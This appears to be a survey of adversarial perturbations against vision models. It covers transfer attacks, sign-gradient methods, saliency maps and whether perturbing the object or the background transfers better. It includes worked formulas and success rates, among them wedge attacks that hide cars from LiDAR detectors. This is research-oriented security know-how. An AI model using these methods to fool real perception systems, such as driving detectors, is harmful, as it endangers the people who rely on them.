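# Which image regions adversarial perturbations should target to transfer between vision models

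## Transfer attacks and the three ways of choosing a region

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, usually too faint for a person to notice, that makes a vision model err. For example, it can make an image classifier, which assigns one label to the whole picture, label a photograph of a dog "ostrich". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described the effect in deep networks and named the altered pictures adversarial examples. It also reported that a perturbation computed on one network often fooled a second network with a different number of layers or different training images. In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, perturbations computed on one small network made an even smaller network misclassify 20.3% of the altered digits. Random noise caused no errors in the smaller network, even though it was larger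 than the perturbations (a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel, against an average distortion of 0.065).

An adversarial perturbation transfers if it was made to fool one model and also fools another. Transfer lets an attacker fool a system without prior access to it, and there is now a good deal of research on whether it depends on which part of the image the perturbation acts on.

### What the attacker can see

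A white-box attacker has access to the whole model, including its weights, and can compute exactly how each pixel influences the output. A black-box attacker cannot see inside the model. In a query attack, the black-box attacker sends trial images to the model and adjusts the perturbation based on its outputs, which may be full scores or only the top label. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes no queries, but computes the perturbation on a surrogate model whose internals are accessible and then submits the finished image to the victim model.

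A query attacker can find out by trial which parts of a picture the victim is sensitive to, while a transfer attacker has to guess them from the surrogate. A region that works well with queries may therefore be of little use without them. In a hybrid approach, the attacker queries the victim to train a surrogate that imitates it. This is not strictly a transfer attack, and Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, thought the number of queries impractical for a dataset as large as ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs.

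An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a label chosen in advance. Targeted attacks are much harder to transfer. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran over a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. One targeted attack succeeded on 100% of images against its own surrogate but on only 0.9% against a vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another). Attacks below are untargeted unless stated otherwise.

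### Why a perturbation carries over

Part of the answer is that many small changes add up. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) considered a linear model, which multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and sums the results. Shifting every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign increases the sum by ε*mn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If each moves by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and the average weight is 0.01, the sum moves by about 5.9, though no single value has visibly changed. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

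Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that deep networks are linear enough for the same thing to happen, and that this also explains transfer. The argument has not held up well in detail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are more nonlinear along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The summation is still worth remembering when an attack perturbs only part of an image, because that reduces *n*.

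Summation explains why one model is fragile better than it explains why two models are fragile in the same direction. Dong and colleagues attribute transfer to similar decision boundaries, which seems right but doesn't explain why the boundaries are similar.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed a testable explanation for transfer. They argued that image datasets contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny change can reverse. Any two networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same non-robust features, so a perturbation that reverses them for one network reverses them for the other.

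To test this, they perturbed each training image until a standard network assigned it a wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new dataset looks entirely mislabelled. Yet a fresh network trained on it reached 43.7% accuracy on the ordinary test images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so the perturbations must have carried information about the classes. They then trained five architectures on such a dataset, made with a ResNet-50 (a widely used convolutional network). The architectures that learned more from it were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

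This account has limits. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) finds that non-robust features are useful only within a single training method. It also finds that adversarial examples hardly transfer between networks trained with different methods, for example between those trained on labels and those trained by contrastive learning, which compares images without labels. Transfer rates between two ordinary classifiers may therefore overstate how well an attack works on a model trained differently.

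A newer explanation, from Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, starts from the observation that networks represent more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions must therefore overlap, so changing one feature affects others. Networks trained on similar data arrange these overlaps similarly. In small synthetic networks, where the experimenters could control the arrangement, transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangements of different networks converged. Their tests on image classifiers found perturbations with the predicted structure, but these classifiers were transformers with a bottleneck built in for the purpose.

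Theory alone does not settle whether the weakness that networks share lies on the object or in the background. A non-robust feature is any fragile pattern that predicts the label, so the texture of grass would qualify if most dogs in the training photographs stand on grass. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) gives a hint in favour of the object. It averaged the perturbations that several networks gave for the same image, which cancelled much of the noise and left recognisable shapes, in one case frogs. The shared weakness may therefore lie largely on the object.

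### The sign-gradient attacks

Nearly every attack in this field is a variation on one optimisation problem:

$$\max_{x'} L(f(x'),y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

Here *x* is the original image, *x′* the altered one, *y* the true label and *f* the surrogate. The loss *L* grows as the surrogate's confidence in the true label falls. The constraint is the perturbation budget, here an L-infinity budget, under which no colour value may change by more than ε. An L2 budget limits the total energy of the change, and an L0 budget limits the number of changed pixels.

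Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size ε. The gradient gives, for each colour value, the direction in which the loss rises, and FGSM keeps only its sign. The iterative version, I-FGSM, takes *T* smaller steps of size α = ε/*T* and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x'_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(x'_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(f(x'_t),y))\big)$$

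The clip returns any value that has strayed beyond the budget. I-FGSM almost always fools its own surrogate but transfers badly. Dong and colleagues blamed its greed: by following the surrogate's gradient at every turn, it ends at a point that suits the surrogate's peculiarities and nobody else's. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total *g* of past gradients and steps along its sign:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu g_t+\frac{\nabla_x L(f(x'_t),y)}{\|\nabla_x L(f(x'_t),y)\|_1},\qquad x'_{t+1}=\mathrm{clip}_{\varepsilon}\big(x'_t+\alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

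The division puts the gradients of different steps on one scale, and μ sets how much of the past survives.

Take one green value of 120 on the 0–255 scale, with the usual settings ε = 16, *T* = 10 and α = 1.6, and let μ be 1. Suppose the normalised gradient at this value is +8 millionths in the first step. The total is then +8, its sign is positive, and the value rises to 121.6. In the second step the gradient turns to −3. I-FGSM would obey it and go back to 120. MI-FGSM adds −3 to the stored +8, gets +5, and goes on to 123.2. Ten steps in the same direction would bring it to 136, exactly at the edge of the budget. (A saved image holds whole numbers only, so 123.2 becomes 123. Wang and colleagues point out that several studies skip this rounding and test images that no ordinary file could store.)

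Taking the sign of the gradient discards its size, so a blade of grass that hardly affects the answer changes by the same 1.6 as the dog's eye. A standard attack therefore spreads over the whole picture unless it is restricted to a region.

In the original experiments of 2017, with the Inception-v3 network as surrogate and Inception-v4 as victim, FGSM succeeded on 28.2% of images, I-FGSM on 22.8% and MI-FGSM on 48.8%. The 2026 benchmark shows the same order with a ResNet-50 surrogate, and also how far newer methods have moved. These are success rates in per cent from Wang and colleagues:

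| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 (victim) | Vision transformer (victim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 11.9 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 7.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 14.5 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 68.4 |

MEF searches for a perturbation whose whole neighbourhood has high loss, rather than an isolated peak. It does not choose a region, yet its success rate on VGG-16, an older convolutional network, is 37 percentage points higher than MI-FGSM's. Any claim that a region improves transfer has to be compared with gains of that size. If an experiment changed both the region and the optimiser, the optimiser could easily account for the whole effect.

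The score in the table is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial images that the victim gets wrong. Papers differ on whether to count images that the victim got wrong before the attack. The formula in the 2026 benchmark counts them if they are in the test set. In that benchmark, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM all score between 39% and 41% against a network hardened by training on adversarial examples. Much of that score is probably the network's ordinary error on clean images.

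### Detectors and segmentation models

An attack on a classifier has to change one answer per image, whereas an object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. One-stage detectors, such as the YOLO family, predict boxes directly at every position of a feature map, the grid of activations that an intermediate layer computes from the image. YOLOv3 outputs 10,647 candidate boxes for a 416 by 416 pixel image, and a clean-up step then discards weak candidates and near-duplicates. Two-stage detectors, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions likely to hold an object, then classify each proposal and adjust its box. Transformer detectors, such as DETR, output a fixed number of predictions (100 in the original design), each either an object with its box or "no object".

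To make the dog vanish, the attacker has to push every candidate that covers it below the threshold at the same time. There may be dozens of these overlapping candidates, and if the attack suppresses only the most confident one, the clean-up step keeps the next best. The candidates also share pixels, so weakening one may strengthen its neighbour. The victim may also generate its candidates differently from the surrogate, which is another reason the attack might not transfer.

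A semantic segmentation model assigns a class to every pixel, so it makes 262,144 predictions for a 512 by 512 image. Changing a few thousand of them along the dog's outline would still leave most of the dog labeled correctly.

The accuracy scores reflect this, as both use intersection over union (IoU), the area the prediction and the truth share divided by the total area they cover. For detectors, a box counts as correct if its class is right and its IoU with a true box passes a threshold, often 0.5. Average precision summarises, for one class, what fraction of the reported boxes are correct as the detector finds more of the true objects. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean over classes, and some benchmarks also average over several thresholds.

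For segmentation, mIoU is IoU computed over pixels for each class, then averaged across classes. If a dog covers 1,000 pixels and the model marks 900 as dog, 600 of them correctly, the IoU for that class is 600/1,300, or 46%. A stronger attack lowers mAP and mIoU but raises ASR. Neither mAP nor mIoU shows how the model failed. For example, mAP falls whether the model misses dogs, labels them as cats or draws boxes where there is no object.

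### Where a region can enter

In a photograph of a dog on grass, the dog's pixels are the foreground and all the others are the background. The grass is also context, meaning surroundings that a model may use to recognise the dog. An attacker can concentrate on the dog in three quite different ways.

The most literal is a hard mask on the perturbation:

$$x'=x+M\odot\delta$$

Here δ is the perturbation, *M* is the region mask, which has a value for every pixel, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. If *M* is 1 on the dog and 0 on the grass, a value of 120 on the dog's ear may end up between 104 and 136, while a value of 90 in the grass stays at 90. Swapping the ones and zeros lets only the grass change. Values between 0 and 1 reduce the allowed change. The mask can come from a hand-drawn outline, a segmentation model or a saliency map, which scores how much each part of the image contributes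 to a model's output.

A weight in the loss works on features. The attacker replaces the usual loss with a weighted sum over a feature map *F*,

$$\min_{x'}\ \sum W\odot F(x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

where *W* is large for features that support the true class. The Feature Importance-aware Attack (FIA), which Wang and colleagues treat as the baseline of this family, obtains *W* by averaging gradients over randomly masked copies of the image. In the photograph, the weights would mostly fall on features of the dog's head and body. But each cell of a deep feature map draws on a wide patch of the image, grass included, and the sign step turns even a faint gradient there into a full-sized move. So the grass changes as much as the dog. What differs is the purpose of the pattern painted on it, which now serves to disturb the dog's features.

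The remaining way is to change regions of the input while computing gradients. For example, the attacker covers the dog's head with a blank square and computes the surrogate's gradient on that picture, so the gradient has to come from the legs, the body and the grass. The attacker then moves the square and computes the next gradient. MaskBlock, one of the attacks in the 2026 benchmark, hides one block after another and accumulates the resulting gradients. The image sent to the victim has no blank squares and shows the whole dog with a faint perturbation all over it. A hidden pixel receives no gradient from the pass in which it is hidden, but it does from other passes. This would amount to a hard mask only if the attacker hid the same region at every step.

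Of these three methods, only the hard mask prevents changes outside the chosen region. Papers describe all three as attacking the object or its important regions, so a gain from one can easily be mistaken for support for another. Experiments with a hard mask test where the perturbation should be placed. Experiments with loss weights test which features it should disturb, wherever the changed pixels are, and experiments that hide parts of the input test which evidence the surrogate should be allowed to use.

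Two questions recur in research on all three. The first is which regions give the best transfer when perturbed: the whole object, its most salient parts, the background or the surrounding context. The second is whether it helps to preserve the object's semantics, meaning its recognisable content. That content can be preserved in the finished image as a person sees it, in the transformed copies an attack uses to compute gradients, or in the feature maps of a perturbation generator, which may keep or lose the object's shape. A perturbation generator is a network trained to output a perturbation for any image in one forward pass. Content can be preserved in one of these places and lost in another. For example, an attack that hides half of a dog in the copies at every step damages the content there, but a person viewing the finished image still sees the whole dog.

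## How saliency maps find regions, and how far models agree on them

An attacker can perturb only the dog in an image by tracing its outline, but needs a saliency map to perturb only the parts of the dog that affect a model's prediction. In a transfer attack, that map has to come from the surrogate model.

### Grad-CAM

The best-known kind of map is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional networks. It uses the feature map of a late layer, where each channel *k*, a small grid *F*<sup>k</sup>, tends to respond to something recognisable, such as an object part. Grad-CAM weights each channel by how much it raises the score *s* of the class in question, and then adds the channels up:

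$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial s}{\partial F^k_{ij}},\qquad \text{map}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_kF^k\Big)$$

*Z* is the number of cells in the grid, so α is the average gradient over the channel. The ReLU sets negative values to zero, because negative cells probably belong to other classes.

Suppose the grid has only 2×2 cells and two channels, and the dog is in the left half. Channel 1 responds to fur, with activations 4 and 1 in the top row and 2 and 0 in the bottom row. Channel 2 responds to grass, with 0 and 5 on top and 1 and 3 below. The gradients of the "dog" score are 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2 in channel 1, which average 0.5, and −0.4, −0.2, 0 and −0.2 in channel 2, which average −0.2. Weighting each channel by its average gives the top left cell 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 0 = 2.0 and the top right 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.5. The bottom left gets 0.8 and the bottom right −0.6.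 The ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the final map is 2.0 and 0 on top and 0.8 and 0 below, which highlights only the dog's half, most strongly at the top.

To turn this into a hard mask, the attacker also has to pick a threshold. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum when they drew boxes around objects. That threshold would keep both left cells here, while a threshold of half the maximum would keep only the top one.

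Grad-CAM needs the network's activations and gradients, but it takes little compute, with one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Its map is coarse. In VGG-16 the map is a 14×14 grid, so each value covers a 16×16-pixel block of a 224-pixel image. Several newer networks end in a 7×7 grid, where each value covers 32×32 pixels. Software enlarges the map smoothly, which hides the blocks but adds no detail.

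Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, measured how much of a saliency map falls on the object. They ran 13 saliency methods on eight networks with 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which the object covered 18% of the picture on average. With Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50, 58% of the map's weight fell inside the object's outline. An attacker who used such a map as a soft mask would therefore put 42% of the weight on the background. Some of that may be context the network uses and some may be blur, but the score can't separate the two.

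### Relevance propagation

Relevance propagation starts from the class score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. Each neuron's share goes to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to their contributions, and the total stays about the same. If two neurons contributed 6 and 4 to a score of 10, they receive 6 and 4. If two thirds of the first neuron's value came from a pixel on a dog's ear, that pixel receives 4 from it.

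The result has a value for every pixel, but the method needs all the weights and activations, plus a separate rule for every type of layer. Transformers need special handling because attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the image. AttnLRP, a version for transformers, splits the relevance equally between the two. Nishankar and colleagues could apply it to only one of their seven transformer-type networks, the original ViT-B/16, because AttnLRP's published rules don't cover the newer forms of attention. On that network, its maps changed about half as much as Grad-CAM's when the input changed slightly (0.93 against 1.94 on their instability score). However, the peak of the AttnLRP map fell inside the object's bounding box on 83% of images, compared with 93% for Grad-CAM. *Relevance Attack on Detectors* uses maps of this family to attack models, by choosing a perturbation that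 suppresses the relevance.

### Covering parts of the image: RISE and D-RISE

Occlusion methods ignore the network's internals. They cover parts of the image and record what happens to the output. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do this with thousands of random masks and score each pixel *p* by

$$S(p)\approx\frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[B]}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(x\odot B_i)\,B_i(p)$$

Here *B*<sub>i</sub> is a random mask, with values near 1 where the picture stays visible and near 0 where it goes dark. 𝔼[*B*] is the mask's average value, and *f* is the probability of the class. In effect, a pixel's score is the average probability over the masks that leave it visible. If the probability of "dog" averages 0.6 when the dog's eye is visible and 0.4 when a tuft of grass is visible, the eye scores 0.6 and the grass scores 0.4.

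RISE makes its masks by smoothly enlarging 7×7 grids and shifting them at random. Masking individual pixels would require far more samples and could itself act as an adversarial perturbation. The sampling still leaves noise, and some RISE maps highlight irrelevant background.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced an insertion score to compare maps. They started from a blurred image, restored its pixels from most to least salient, and averaged the class probability along the way. On a ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.727 and Grad-CAM 0.677, so RISE was better at finding the pixels the network relied on. RISE used 8,000 masked images per photograph. Because it needs only inputs and outputs, an attacker could run it on the victim, but that would make the attack a query attack, with 8,000 queries per picture. Running RISE on the surrogate avoids those queries but is still slow.

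A detector has no single class score to record, so *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduces D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors that measures how well a detection survives the masking. D-RISE compares the original box with every candidate box on the masked image, multiplies three numbers for each pair and keeps the highest product. The numbers are the IoU of the two boxes, the similarity of their class probabilities and the candidate's objectness, which is the detector's confidence that the box holds any object. A candidate with an IoU of 0.8, a class similarity of 0.9 and an objectness of 0.5 scores 0.36.

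Computing a saliency map with 5,000 masks took about 70 seconds for YOLOv3 and 170 seconds for Faster R-CNN on one data-centre GPU. Finer masks, on a 30×30 grid, produced speckled maps. Still, the map's peak fell on the object's outline for 85% of YOLOv3's detections, compared with 42% for Grad-CAM. Many YOLOv3 detections share a feature map, so Grad-CAM highlights every similar object in the picture instead of only the one being explained.

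D-RISE also showed that a detector's salient region can lie outside the object's bounding box. The detectors used the tap above a sink to detect the sink, and ski poles to detect skis. Petsiuk and colleagues checked that such findings were real by training a YOLOv3 on photographs in which a coloured dot marked one corner of every fire hydrant's box. When the dot later caused false detections, the maps highlighted it.

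### From shared regions to transfer

These maps can help a transfer attack target regions that both the surrogate and the victim rely on. If both models recognise a dog by its head, a perturbation that disrupts the head for one should disrupt it for the other. Perturbing a patch of grass that only the surrogate relies on would be wasted effort. Attention losses, which lower the map's values on the object while the attacker computes the perturbation, are based on the same idea.

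This reasoning assumes that the two models rely on the same regions, and that a perturbation that damages a region for one model damages it for the other. Most of the evidence is about the first assumption.

### Segmentation models: different maps of the same object

In *SegTrans* (October 2025), Song, Zhou and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to a surrogate segmentation model, FCN, and three victim models, PSPNet, DeepLabV1 and DeepLabV3+. Given the same image, the four models responded most strongly to clearly different parts of the same object. Song and colleagues argue that a perturbation computed on FCN therefore overfits to the parts FCN uses, and that this "feature fixation" is one reason attacks on segmentation models transfer poorly.

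This evidence is thin because the heat maps were compared by eye, on a single image, with no overlap score. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found considerable differences between the maps of two InceptionV3 networks that differed only in their training run. Some of the disagreement among the four segmentation models may also come from variation between training runs.

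The attack results in *SegTrans* also suggest that differing maps are a smaller obstacle than differing backbones, the networks that compute the features a segmentation model uses. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, the SegTrans attack, computed on an FCN with a ResNet-50 backbone, cut the mIoU of a DeepLabV1 with the same backbone from 58.9 to 1.4. It cut the mIoU of an FCN with a MobileNet backbone from 53.0 to 10.6. If the regions in the heat maps decided transfer, switching from FCN to DeepLabV1 would probably have weakened the attack more. But SegTrans is meant to overcome feature fixation, so a plain attack might behave differently.

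### LiDAR detectors: maps that work on another model

*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (You, Xu and Demetriou, 2026) is the most direct test of shared regions, though it uses 3D point clouds rather than photographs. A LiDAR sensor produces a point cloud by sweeping its surroundings with a laser and recording the points where the beam hits something. The paper studies PointPillars and SECOND, two detectors that find cars in such clouds.

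They made their maps with Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients as the input moves in steps from a neutral starting point to its real value. They then placed each car's map on a common 64×32 grid, seen from above and aligned with the car's bounding box, and summed the maps over thousands of scenes to get one map for cars in general. To attack, they divided the space around a car into one-degree wedges fanning out from the sensor, and shifted or deleted the points in the wedges that ranked highest on the map. They counted an attack as successful if the detector no longer found the car. They allowed their attacker to query the victim, but picking wedges from an existing map of a different detector needs no queries.

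With 30 wedges per car, on the KITTI driving dataset, the shares of hidden cars in per cent were:

| Map made on | SECOND (victim) | PointPillars (victim) |
|---|---|---|
| SECOND | 88.12 | 97.63 |
| PointPillars | 94.84 | 98.88 |
| Both, combined | 95.29 | 99.44 |

Saliency maps also transferred between datasets. With 20 wedges against PointPillars, a map made on KITTI hid 96.64% of the cars in nuScenes, another driving dataset, slightly more than nuScenes' own map did (96.04%). A joint map of both datasets hid 96.90%. On KITTI, the joint map hid 88.15% of the cars, slightly less than KITTI's own map (88.42%) but more than the nuScenes map (83.82%).

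So a map from one detector was a good guide to the other. The gains from combining maps are too small to support a strong conclusion, and the 30-wedge limit is generous. Hiding every car took 30 wedges when the map ranked them and 50, the whole region around the car, when they were picked at random. The ranking's advantage is clearer with 20 wedges on nuScenes, where it hid 96.55% of the cars and an earlier method aimed at the centre of the car hid 78.29%.

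There are two reasons not to carry this LiDAR result over to photographs. First, laser points lie only on the surfaces that face the sensor, so any detector has to find its evidence along the car's near edges. Pixels fill the whole picture, which gives two models much more room to differ. Second, deleting points removes evidence for every detector that might have used it, while a faint perturbation of a photograph leaves the evidence in place and shifts pixel values in a direction computed on the surrogate. The LiDAR result therefore supports the idea that models rely on shared regions, but tells us little about whether that shift would work on another model.

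### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Attackers most need saliency maps to agree when transferring perturbations from convolutional networks to transformers, but a direct overlap score, such as the IoU between the salient regions of a ResNet and a vision transformer, is hard to find. The closest measure is a cross-test by Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. They generated a saliency map on one network, revealed the image to a second network in the map's order of importance, and computed the insertion score on the second network. They rescaled this score so that 0 is the second network's confidence on a fully blurred image and 1 is its confidence on the original.

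Across 5,000 ImageNet images, newer networks, both convolutional and transformer, scored around 0.8 on one another's maps, so they agreed substantially on which pixels are enough to recognise an object. A score of 0.8 does not mean that the maps overlap by 80%, because any order that reveals the object early scores well. The networks still clustered by family, and transformers trained with a convolutional teacher were closer to the convolutional networks.

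The agreement was also asymmetric. Maps from older convolutional networks (VGG-19 and an early ResNet-50) worked well on every type of network, but maps from ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design, scored much lower on the older networks. Jiang and colleagues infer that the older networks use fewer features, probably a subset of those newer ones use. An attacker might therefore do better to find the region with an older surrogate, whichever model computes the perturbation, but Jiang and colleagues did not test this with an attack.

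Other, less precise comparisons also suggest that saliency maps from different models agree more on the object than on its parts. *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures* (2023) cut out the regions marked by one architecture's map and found that other architectures trained on the same data could still recognise them, though less well if the map was Grad-CAM. In *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), three vision transformers all concentrated their saliency on the object but distributed it differently across it.

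The choice of saliency map can make models appear to disagree when they don't, or hide a real disagreement. Nishankar and colleagues measured the percentage of map weight that falls inside the object's outline for a convolutional network and three transformers. One such map, VarGrad, measures how much the gradient at each pixel varies when noise is added to the image.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
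|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58 | 56 | 51 | 27 |
| VarGrad | 58 | 40 | 39 | 57 |
| Plain gradient | 44 | 30 | 29 | 38 |

Grad-CAM suggests that EfficientViT-B2 hardly uses the object, while VarGrad suggests that it uses the object about as much as the ResNet does. The error is more likely in Grad-CAM. EfficientViT's attention lets every cell of the last feature map draw on the whole image, so a strong cell no longer marks where the evidence is. Pixel-level maps have a different problem. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) found that gradient maps of a vision transformer show its 16×16 patches as visible tiles, which a ResNet's maps lack. An overlap score would count part of that tiling as disagreement about the object.

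### When a faithful map is a poor guide

Even a saliency map that is exactly right about the surrogate may mislead, because a region that is enough for recognition may not be necessary to the victim. Jiang and colleagues searched each image for minimal sets of patches that kept at least 90% of a network's confidence. For one ResNet-50 with modern training, they found an average of 11 such sets per image, each of about 6 patches out of 49. If an attack spoils a dog's head, a network like that may still recognise the dog from its legs and tail. A saliency map blends these alternatives into one picture or shows only the strongest.

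Partial damage to a region also affects networks differently. Jiang and colleagues removed patches from the minimal sets one by one and counted the combinations that still kept half the confidence. They found about 300 per image for the older ResNet-50 and over 7,000 for the transformer Swin-T. The same damage may therefore change the ResNet's prediction but only lower the transformer's confidence, even if both rely on the same region, such as the head. The difference came more from the normalisation layers, which rescale activations inside the network, than from the attention mechanism. Replacing the transformer's normalisation layers with the type common in convolutional networks removed about 80% of these combinations.

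Hiding a region affects a model differently from perturbing it. RISE covers the dog's head completely, so its map reflects the head's shape as well as its texture. A perturbation of 16 levels out of 255 preserves the shape and changes fragile patterns, which Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features. The region whose removal lowers the model's score most may not be the region where those patterns are easiest to reverse, and the map doesn't show which way to change them.

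A saliency map made on the clean photograph becomes outdated during the attack, because the perturbation changes the surrogate's activations and gradients. Small changes to the input altered Grad-CAM maps from ViT-B/16 about seven times as much as those from ResNet-50. Recomputing the map at every step keeps it current, but also fits the perturbation more closely to the surrogate, which is why I-FGSM transfers badly.

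## Confining the perturbation to the object or the background

A hard mask is the most direct test of whether a perturbation's location matters. Without one, most attacks spread over the image regardless of where the object is. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) averaged the perturbations of six common attacks and compared the results with a map of where the main object usually lies. They concluded that most attacks search the whole image plane regardless of its content, while the classifier's activations are high where the object is.

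FGSM was bound to change the background, since it moves almost every colour value by ε regardless of what the network relies on. The perturbation maps are more informative for attacks such as DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, which look for the smallest L2 change and can leave the background unchanged. But even those maps show only where the changes are, and some of the changes may not affect the network's output. Prakash and colleagues computed the perturbations with full access to the network and did not test transfer.

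### Comparing the foreground with the background

To find out which changes matter, an experimenter has to restrict the attack to one region at a time. In *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used segmentation software to separate each image into foreground and background. They then ran the same attack, changing one, three or five pixels, on the whole image, on the foreground and on the background. The attack searched by differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions (here 400, each giving a pixel's position and new colour) and recombines the better ones for up to 100 rounds. The table shows the untargeted success rates in per cent. Each CIFAR-10 cell gives the results for one, three and five pixels, and each ImageNet cell gives the result for one pixel.

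| Network | Whole image | Foreground | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv (CIFAR-10) | 12.8 / 47.0 / 51.2 | 11.8 / 40.2 / 41.2 | 6.2 / 19.4 / 20.6 |
| NiN (CIFAR-10) | 21.0 / 67.8 / 75.4 | 19.2 / 59.8 / 60.0 | 9.8 / 35.6 / 35.2 |
| VGG-16 (CIFAR-10) | 43.4 / 88.4 / 92.0 | 41.6 / 79.6 / 79.0 | 18.2 / 51.4 / 48.2 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 11.2 | 10.7 | 6.9 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
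| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

A one-pixel attack succeeds almost as often when confined to the foreground as when it can use the whole image, but about half as often or less when confined to the background. The comparison is fair in that the attacker changes the same number of pixels in every column. The ImageNet rows are based on few successes, though. Each network was tested on 420 images, and on ResNet-50 the attack succeeded on 15 with the whole image, 13 with the foreground and 4 with the background.

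The gap between foreground and background also depends partly on how thoroughly the attack searches. An attacker who can change five pixels can do anything that an attacker with three can, so success should never fall as the number rises. Yet on VGG-16 the background success rate drops from 51.4% with three pixels to 48.2% with five. Wang and colleagues also ran a targeted attack towards each of the nine wrong classes and counted an image as fooled if at least one run produced its target class. With this larger search, five-pixel attacks fooled VGG-16 on 93.2% of images when they could change any part of the image, 90.6% when confined to the foreground and 66.8% when confined to the background. Background attacks still succeeded less often, but the gap was smaller than in the table.

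This was a query attack that read each network's class probabilities after every trial and could need about 40,000 trials per image. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a pixel found by attacking one network also fooled another.

An attacker does much better when allowed to change every background pixel slightly. Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, drew a box around the object in nine photographs and set ε to zero inside it. They then attacked an Inception-v3 network through the remaining pixels with projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of I-FGSM. Average confidence in the correct class fell from 0.71 to 0.0002, and the correct class was not among the network's top ten guesses for any altered image. The network had misclassified one of the nine, a kite, before the attack.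 After the attack, it classified a great white shark as a parachute and a snail as a bakery. Changing 15.5% of the pixels was enough to make it misclassify a hammer.

The experiment shows that a white-box attack can succeed by perturbing only the background. It doesn't show that the background is as good a target as the object, because Rothberg and colleagues ran no object-only attack on Inception-v3, and nine images are too few to estimate a success rate. They also didn't test transfer, and white-box success is a poor predictor of it, as the benchmark results for I-FGSM show. On CIFAR-10, their background attack lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 95.17% to 59.26%.

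### Masks drawn from saliency

The idea of choosing the pixels to perturb from a saliency map goes back to the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues published in 2016. JSMA is a targeted white-box attack. For each input value *x*<sub>i</sub> it asks whether raising that value would increase the score of the target class *t* and lower the scores of the other classes. If both hold, the value's saliency is

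$$S_i=\frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i}\cdot\Big|\sum_{j\neq t}\frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}\Big|$$

and otherwise it is zero. Suppose the target is "cat". If raising a value on the dog's ear increases the cat score at a rate of 0.3 and lowers the other scores at a combined rate of 0.2, its saliency is 0.06. A value in the grass that raises the cat score at a rate of 0.5 but also raises the others gets zero. JSMA changes the most salient pixels, recomputes the map and repeats, so the mask grows along with the perturbation.

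Later attacks separate the object from the background. *CAMERAS* (2021) introduces a sharper kind of class activation map and confines a PGD attack with ε = 12/255 to the pixels that rank highest on it. This made the perturbation much harder to see, and it fooled the network about as often. *Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021) trains a perturbation generator to produce its own saliency map, on the grounds that a segmentation outline leaves a visible edge and doesn't show which parts of the object matter more.

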